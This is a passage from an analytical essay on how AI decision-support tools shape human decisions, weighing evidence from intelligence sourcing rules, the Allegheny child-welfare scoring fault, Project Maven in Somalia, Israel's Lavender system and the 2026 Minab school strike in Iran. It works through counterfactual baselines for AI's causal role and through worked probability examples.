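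In conclusions reprinted by OnTheIssues, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the intelligence it had received did not support the estimate's judgement that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and mostly larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War.

Today's citation rules might not have prevented the mistake. An analyst could have correctly cited dozens of DIA reports in separate endnotes. ICD 206 requires analysts to take the descriptor of an intelligence source from the source document, but the DIA had not tried to validate Curveball, so its reports had no test results to include in a descriptor. The source summary statement, the part of the rules that is still optional, would have been the best protection. In it, analysts identify which sources are "meaningfully corroborative", and an honest statement would have shown how much depended on one man whom no CIA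 officer had questioned.

### The worked example with a dependent report

A hidden link between sources can change a decision even when nobody lies. In the original three-source example, the classifier's flag had a likelihood ratio of 6, the analyst's report 4 and the intercept 3. Suppose the analyst saw the flag before writing the report, and the commander doesn't know this.

An analyst's report may add less for a reader who already has the classifier's flag if the analyst has seen the flag too. In the worked example, the classifier flagged 60 military and 90 civilian buildings out of 1,000. An analyst working independently might correctly report 80% of military buildings as military and wrongly report 20% of civilian ones as military, a ratio of 4. Among the flagged buildings, that means 48 military and 18 civilian. An analyst who has seen the flag might be readier to agree with it, and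 report 90% of the flagged military buildings and 60% of the flagged civilian ones as military. That makes 54 of each, and the ratio falls to 90%/60% = 1.5.

| Evidence added | Analyst worked independently | Analyst had seen the flag |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| Classifier's flag | 40% | 40% |
| Analyst's report | 72.7% | 50% |
| Intercept | 88.9% | 75% |

The three ratios now multiply to 6 × 1.5 × 3 = 27, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 3. The probability is 75%, which is "likely" in ICD 203's terms and below the 80% threshold. A commander who believes the report is independent will still calculate 88.9%, or "very likely", and approve the strike.

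The commander's mistake is an assumption about how the sources are connected, so an investigator who checks each output separately could miss it. An analyst's report can still be useful even if the analyst saw the flag first. Here the commander would have been right to act if the report had a ratio of at least 2, and an analyst who saw the flag but then examined fresh images from another day might easily have added that much. Investigators should therefore ask whether the analyst saw the flag and what they looked at afterward.

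### Do the rules work?

ICD 203 requires every agency to evaluate its own reports against the standards. ODNI runs a wider programme of reviews and reports the findings to Congress and the agencies. Outsiders have had little information about these reviews. Van Gelder (2019) criticised the scale ODNI uses to rate reports and noted that even the document describing it did not appear to be publicly available. He also questioned whether the method was efficient and how it treated expertise.

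In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can apply the standards consistently. Fifteen trained raters used a scoring guide based on ICD 203 to assess 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but scores averaged across a group were reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters per report. An audit with one reviewer per report could therefore give a misleading picture of how well an agency complies.

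Raters who see only the finished report can check whether it names the most important source, but even if they all agree, they cannot tell whether the analyst named the right one. Testing that would require an ablation experiment, in which only some analysts receive the named source.

AI checking could improve agencies' audit scores without improving their evidence. A tool that compares drafts with tradecraft standards should be good at catching a missing endnote or a confusing mixture of probability terms. But it will approve a report that treats two dependent sources as independent unless it also has access to what each analyst read before writing.

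### One model behind several reports

Agencies that use the same AI model could recreate the problem with Curveball even if none of them copies another's work. If the model mistakes a certain kind of walled school for a barracks, all of their reports could contain that mistake. The agencies might still honestly describe their analyses as independent, because they studied images taken on different days by different satellites. Breaking Defense describes strong demand across the military for Maven's data-sharing platform and image-analysis tools, so this kind of overlap is a realistic concern.

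Suppose two agencies each use a classifier that flags 60% of military buildings and 10% of civilian ones. If the classifiers err independently, both will flag 36% of military buildings and 1% of civilian ones. Two flags together then have a likelihood ratio of 36, which raises the probability that a building is military from 10% to 80%, enough for the commander to act with no other evidence. If the classifiers are built on the same model, both might flag 55% of military buildings and 8% of civilian ones. The ratio is then only about 6.9, and the probability is 43%, compared with 40% from one agency's flag alone.

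Language models could cause the familiar problem of circular reporting. One agency's model might summarise a report, and a second agency's model might find the summary in a shared library and use it in a new assessment. A third agency would then see two differently worded documents and could mistake them for independent sources. The rule on citing the most original source would expose the loop only if every tool involved had kept a link to the first report.

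The newer rules help somewhat. If both reports give the model's name and version, as ICS 206-01 calls for, a careful reader can notice the overlap. ICD 505 also requires a central registry of the agencies' AI models, and the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer decides what the entries contain. The registry would be much more useful here if each entry named the underlying model, because products with different names can share one. Ellis said the CIA wants to use several vendors to avoid depending on a single company. That should also reduce shared errors, but it can't rule them out if the models learned from similar data.

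Agencies can measure how much two tools' errors overlap by running both on buildings whose use they already know. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of civilian buildings and their errors are independent, about 10 in every 1,000 civilian buildings should be flagged by both. If both flag 80, they share most of their errors, and a flag from the second tool adds little evidence to a flag from the first.

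## What deployed systems show about AI's influence

An agency that tests its classifiers on known buildings learns how often they are wrong, but not how people act on the mistakes in practice. Once a system is in use, nobody assigns its outputs at random the way researchers did in the Dane County bail trial. A risk tool gives high scores to cases that would have worried people anyway, and a military may adopt a targeting tool while also changing its rules for strikes. Researchers therefore have to find a comparison that arose by accident, or rely on counts and witness accounts.

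### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as past welfare involvement and criminal justice history. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

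The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero for parts of a family's history, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score, though it was usually close to the right one. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

A fault like this works as a natural experiment. Normally the score and the worker's own reading come from the same records, so agreement between them reveals little about the score's influence. Here the fault changed the score on the screen, but the worker could still open the family's correct history.

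Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, hotline workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Social workers who visited the investigated families opened a case for more than half of those in the first group and 15% of those in the second, which suggests that the hotline workers had good reasons for departing from the score.

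The reverse comparison tests the score's influence more directly. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers also resisted false alarms, though less completely. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled by mistake. The 57% doesn't measure the false label's effect, because workers would have investigated many of these families without it.

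The tool still changed what workers did. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. As in Dane County, the total did not show the change in who was affected. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but the rise came in the month the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no apparent change in policy or in the types of call at that time.

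The tool raised investigations of high-risk families by 13 percentage points, yet it made no difference when the score came out far too low. One possible explanation is that workers had learned from the tool what a high-risk record looks like and applied that lesson even when the score was wrong. A but-for test on one displayed score would miss this influence. Another possibility is that the fault mainly affected families whom workers would have investigated anyway, since it could only erase a history that existed, and a badly underestimated family probably had a long one.

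The recalculated scores are also imperfect. Some differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call. An investigation could have caused such changes, which would make the tool's original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the database fault.

They also suggest that these workers did well because they could consult the original records and had learned the job before there was a score. Staff who start with the tool might be worse at noticing its mistakes. The direction of an error can matter too. A Maryland study they cite found that judges tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted ones that were mistakenly harsh.

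### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. It reached Somalia that December, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used data from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to examine what happened to civilians there before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from the version published in The Intercept, a US news outlet. The last row below is calculated from those figures.

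| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, the increase could easily be due to chance. The main question is why US forces struck so much more often.

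Shabibi acknowledges other possible reasons. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The rules had already begun to loosen in 2016, when the Obama administration decided to allow airstrikes in defence of American and African troops, according to The War Horse.

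A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, so counting strikes more carefully won't isolate Maven's effect. The new designation came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. Comparing those nine months with the first nine months after Maven arrived would hold the designation constant, though it wouldn't account for contractors or the course of the fighting.

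Longer-term figures also suggest that policy matters a great deal. A count quoted by Common Dreams gives 48 strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 during Biden's four years. Maven spread across the US military from 2022, in the middle of Biden's term, so its wider use did not by itself bring strikes in Somalia back to the 2019 level.

The starting date is also a problem. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helpful, although more than half its detections were wrong. The "after" period therefore includes an unknown length of time when the operators had Maven but weren't using it.

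The casualty data are also uncertain. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" when it has at least two credible sources and a confirmed or likely US strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts at least 91 deaths since 2007 in incidents rated fair or confirmed by US forces. The four-year comparison has at least 104, so it presumably includes some weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its ratings. The US military had confirmed only five deaths. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that observers can mistake another country's strike for an American one. These errors would distort the comparison if they were more common in one period than the other.

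The published analysis does not claim that Maven caused the rise. It calls establishing AI's role across a large enough sample "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to advocates who promise fewer deaths, but the data can't rule out a reduction, since nobody knows how many civilians would have died in 153 strikes without Maven.

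Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google left the project, replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon.

### Two individual strikes

Shabibi also describes a strike in which one output's influence is easier to see. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

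If that account is right, the detection probably passes the but-for test, because the commander could hardly have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. But someone might have spotted it a minute later, and detecting a vehicle is different from judging it hostile. Even so, this one sequence is better evidence of influence than the rise in Somalia's totals.

For most strikes, outsiders cannot even establish whether AI was used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died when the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which ran the operation, said that computer vision had helped find targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi.

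When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. If that is true, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, because an inquiry would also find none if AI had been used but nobody had recorded it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

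### Testimony about Lavender

Officers can describe how they used a machine's output, which strike counts can't show. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation of the AI system of that name based on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to Progressive Hub's repost, all six had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. *‘Lavender’* reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza.

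According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams as B., spoke of "just a few seconds".

The 20 seconds is one person's account of their own practice, so it shouldn't be treated as an average for the army. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. But what the officer checked matters more than the time it took. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) puts the reported error rate at 10%, with examples such as a man who shared a Hamas member's name or someone who had inherited a phone number. Checking that a target is male would not catch a man marked for either reason. If the testimony is accurate, this review would have missed many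 of the system's mistakes, however carefully the officer did it.

The Israeli military replied in 2024 that the system's data was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, like Douer and Meyer's operator who fires whenever a light comes on. The reply would be more informative if the military published how long reviews took and how many of Lavender's nominations were rejected by officers.

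The dispute returned in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary co-directed by Yuval Abraham, who had written the 2024 investigation. The film draws on 24 unnamed military or intelligence sources, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). The IDF, Israel's military, categorically rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or even whether they had served. In October it denied letting AI select targets, Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. By then it was also questioning what the witnesses were in a position to know, objecting that the film used staff who were not fully qualified to testify, according to Shapiro (2026) in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*.

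The witnesses' anonymity is also the stronger objection. Unnamed witnesses can give useful evidence about their own work, such as what appeared on the screen and which checks their superiors required. They are much less reliable on how often the same thing happened elsewhere, and readers can't check their unit, rank or dates of service. They may also have reasons to blame the machine, although a source who claims "zero added-value as a human" is criticizing his own role too.

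Repeated coverage adds less evidence than it seems to. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's report on Lavender used the same sources as +972's. Since Abraham worked on both the investigation and the film, some of the film's 24 witnesses may be among the investigation's six original sources. Counting every report as independent evidence would repeat the mistake analysts made with Curveball.

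Testimony about single approvals also leaves out the effect of speed. The opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI's main contribution was the number of targets. According to one published account, the military chief told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief answered that the army didn't have that many approved. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war.

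The anecdote supports the claim that targets were scarce, but it also makes it harder to know what the army would have done without AI. Netanyahu reportedly went on to say that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Without it, the army might have struck fewer places, or it might have bombed with less intelligence behind each strike. As in Somalia, the demand for strikes and the ability to find targets rose at the same time.

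### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it captures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny scoring fault | The effect of changing the displayed score while the family's records stay the same | Whether people with less time or information would catch the errors |
| Somalia strike counts | The whole change in practice, including pace | How much of the change was due to Maven |
| Lavender testimony | How officers say they used the output | How common that practice was, and what would have happened without the system |

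Armed forces could produce evidence more like Allegheny's from ordinary operations. Software outages, faulty updates and changes to a detection threshold all change the system's output but not the scene on the ground. Maven's gradual rollout could help too. Kraus writes that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, so an analyst with access could compare sites that received it early with similar sites still waiting, under the same rules of engagement. But somebody would have to record which strikes used Maven's output, and Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that this didn't reliably happen.

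Researchers would still need testimony to judge where the results apply. The Allegheny workers caught bad scores by reading the families' records. Their success would be a poor guide to a unit like the one Lavender's reviewers described, where officers did not have to open the underlying intelligence.

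## The Minab school strike and the dispute over AI's part in it

Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether AI helped find the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. For the strike on the primary school in Minab, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review have told reporters that Maven recommended the site. That is more than outsiders usually learn, but the Pentagon hasn't published the review, and almost everyone who has described it spoke anonymously.

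### The strike

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, then phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers around 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. The second came less than a minute later.

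A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars identified 157 victims by name, but the county prosecutor announced 156 deaths in April. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Elsewhere, 168 is the total for children and adults together.

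The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, and President Trump has at times blamed Iran. But The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it.

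### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building used to belong to the base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. Later images show three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

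The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement, MARS, is years late. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets never learned of it.

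The age of the images explains less about the strike than it might seem to. The Decoder cites a figure of seven years, which would date the imagery to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a commercial image from 2018 that already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the site's label was more out of date than the imagery, and a careful look at the old images could have revealed a school.

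Senior officers had also received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to a 7 July CNN report cited by Common Dreams. Three anonymous sources told CNN that commanders went ahead anyway, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

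According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), in which China's state news agency summarizes the CNN report, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated entries for the mobile targets that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school, were still out of date when the war began.

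### What Maven did in Iran

Officials have described Maven's general role on the record. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that the system combined data and worked out which unit was best placed to attack a target, and with what weapons. Commanders could ask for lists of a certain type of target, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

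According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, compared with more than 1,000 on the first day.

The evidence about this target is weaker. EconoTimes attributes it to a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the internal review. The sources said military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day.

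"Recommended" could describe two different events, and EconoTimes' account fits either. Maven may have picked the site out of a much longer list, in which case its ranking helped determine that the school was attacked. Or commanders may already have decided to hit every Guard naval base, and Maven did little more than a database search, returning the buildings that the database placed inside those bases.

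Maven cannot have created the mistaken label, because the label is older than Maven. The New Arab infers from the satellite images that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago, and Project Maven began in 2017. The software may still have helped preserve the label. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said intelligence agencies build their target databases on the Maven Smart System, and that an entry may not get another review until someone considers a strike.

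Maven also contained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and reports of what it did conflict. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Defense One (2026) objects to the phrase "Claude-based system" being used for the system at Central Command, because the chatbot is one part of a larger platform.

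None of these reports identifies anything the model wrote about the school, so we don't know whether it produced any output about the building or how much it influenced the strike. The evidence is clearer in another case from the same war. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military began planning a response to a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it.

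### Rival explanations

The first explanation was human error. In its March report, The New York Times said investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but officials thought this unlikely. The Washington Post (2026) also said the target list probably contained an intelligence error. A week later, Albergotti's article in Semafor went further and blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

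They argued that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that people had selected long in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise lists of such targets, and human reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a reviewer notices something odd, computer-vision software can compare old and new images.

This is good evidence about where the mistake began, but weaker evidence about what happened in February, because it largely describes what the military normally does. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested the image comparison. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is a reason to use AI to check targets, but it doesn't clear the AI system the staff had, which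 reportedly raised no alarm.

In July, CNN's sources instead blamed senior commanders, saying that ignoring warnings had "directly contributed" to the strike. Both their account and Semafor's could be true, because analysts could have left a bad entry in the database and commanders could then have ignored a warning about it.

Bloomberg's reporting in September attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review said some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do for Minab. His headline says the Pentagon "blames AI", but his article also lists two other failures, the outdated intelligence and staff cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

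If staff believed that Maven was checking the age of the data, they may have skipped a check they would otherwise have made. Maven would then have influenced the decision by giving no warning, much as Karraz and Shahin suggest a medical system can. But "some personnel" could mean a few people or hundreds, and the reports don't establish that any of them worked on this target.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same people. If a commander had read that the data were years old, the lack of a warning from Maven could hardly explain why that commander approved the strike. The accounts can both be true if commanders dismissed the database alerts while staff below them trusted Maven. To settle this, the inquiry would have to establish who saw which message, and when.

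Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But since the strike, Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, although it still can't correct the official database.

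Erfan treats these changes as a repair of the gap that contributed to the strike. The changes show that such a check was technically possible within months, but not that Palantir had promised one in February. The contract and the instructions given to users would be better evidence of a promise. They matter because a missing warning counts as a cause only if someone could normally have expected it.

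Two later statements do not settle how much AI influenced the strike. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that does not show how much Maven affected the decision. In November, former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). But software that builds target lists from a faulty database can perform as programmed and still recommend a school.

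The databases that researchers use to count AI incidents also differ on the case. An AI-written entry in OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) classes it as an incident on the grounds that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike. The wording on the AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page, which describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated, fits the evidence better.

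Each explanation for the strike can look better supported than it is because several accounts repeat the same reporting. Common Dreams, The New Arab and Yuan all summarise the same CNN report. EconoTimes, Erfan and The Yeshiva World all rely on Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times story about the analyst's note seems to come from Bloomberg too. The original reporters may also have spoken to some of the same officials, who could have reasons to blame another agency, a superior or a piece of software.

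### Four baselines

The table compares what happened with four alternatives. Its judgements are estimates based on public reporting, and each could change if the missing fact became public.

| Alternative | Would it have saved the school? | What that implies about AI | Main missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Maven, but the same database and staff | Perhaps not | Slight influence if planners would have chosen the site anyway, large if not | How high the site ranked, and who or what ranked it |
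| A Maven that flagged stale data | Quite possibly | Large influence from a missing warning, if staff would have heeded it | What staff had been told Maven would check |
| The same recommendation, with more time for review | Probably, if reviewers used recent images | Slight influence from the output itself, possibly large from the speed | Who reviewed the site, and what they looked at |
| The same Maven, with an updated database | Almost certainly | None directly, because this tests the data | Why nobody acted on the 2019 note |

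The US military has made this kind of mistake without Maven. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. The Guard's navy was a top target, so planners would probably have put the base on any first-day target list. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit 12 other structures in the compound, which suggests a plan to destroy the whole site.

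On the other hand, Maven cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. Without it, the staff might have had to start the war with a shorter list. If they could have prepared only 400 targets, for example, the school would have been attacked that day only if it ranked in the first 400. CNN's sources put it among the lower-priority targets. That doesn't necessarily contradict the navy's high priority, since a building can rank low within an important base.

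Even a short delay could have saved lives, because Iran had closed its schools about an hour before the missiles hit and parents were already arriving. A strike the next morning would probably have destroyed an empty building. So even if Maven made little difference to whether the United States ever attacked the school, it could have greatly affected how many children died.

If Maven had been able to flag stale data, its chance of preventing the strike would have depended on how likely it was to flag the site and how likely staff were to act on the flag. As a hypothetical example, if it flagged 80% of sites like this one and staff acted on half of the flags, the chance of preventing the strike would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If staff ignored nine flags in ten, the chance would be 8%.

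The bypassed database alerts are a reason to lean towards the lower figure. But they reportedly applied to Iranian targets in general, so a commander could not tell from them which entries were wrong. A message that this building had a football pitch and its own street entrance would have been much harder to ignore.

Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets", MyJoyOnline reports. But if each target took one analyst an hour to review, a team of 50 would get through 1,000 targets in 20 hours. That would fit into the 48 hours before the strikes, so people don't have to approve lists quickly just because software produces them quickly.

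Central Command may not have had 50 suitable people to spare. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Extra time would have helped only if reviewers had looked beyond the database, since earlier reviews had failed to correct the entry. The military has an optional procedure called target vetting for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

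**An updated database.** Albergotti's military experts said that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. Nobody would then have aimed at the building, though it would still have been in some danger because it stood less than 100 yards from the base (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Of the four changes, updating the database is the most likely to have saved the children, and it requires no change to Maven.

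The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship, and these might have protected the school despite the old entry. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the lists were known to be out of date and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the office's work on updating them.

Maven's ranking may have mattered as well as the old entry. If the site reached the strike list only because Maven ranked it highly, both the entry and the ranking pass the but-for test. The public evidence supports a firm conclusion about the entry, but the conclusion about the ranking depends on that condition.

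### The unpublished inquiry

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in up to three stages. Cohen's sources say analysts finished the first two within a week, and that these indicated the US was responsible for hitting the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

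A US official gave CNN another explanation. The Pentagon had given the case to a general from outside Central Command, and the official said this investigation replaced the third stage because a body with no part in the strike needed to examine the incident. The DIA had supplied the faulty target data, so there was a reasonable case for not involving it. One of Cohen's sources replied that the investigation and the DIA's review could have gone ahead together. The review would not have decided who was at fault, but it could have given the investigators evidence.

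The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. The same US official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years, involved several layers of the system and needed further examination. Other sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation and let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved in the strike. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

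Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By comparison, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain its operation.

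In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by the 26th when the report would be published. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported two days after Crow's letter that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. As of early December, no outlet appears to have reported its release.

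Some of the missing facts may become harder to recover. Maven has since undergone dozens of changes, so a rerun on today's version would not show what the staff saw in February. The language model may be different too, since Klare reports that the government has barred Anthropic from military work and recruited other companies in its place. To learn why Maven recommended the school, investigators would need a preserved copy of the February system, the database as it stood that morning, and the list in its original order.

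## How investigators have separated machine error from human error

The Minab inquiry is unfinished, but investigators have completed others into cases where people relied on information combined from several sources. One concerned a self-driving test car, another an air-defence system, and a third a drone strike for which no published finding attributes fault to an AI component.

### The test car in Tempe

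On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the software's log, videos of the road and the operator, the operator's phone records and an interview with her.

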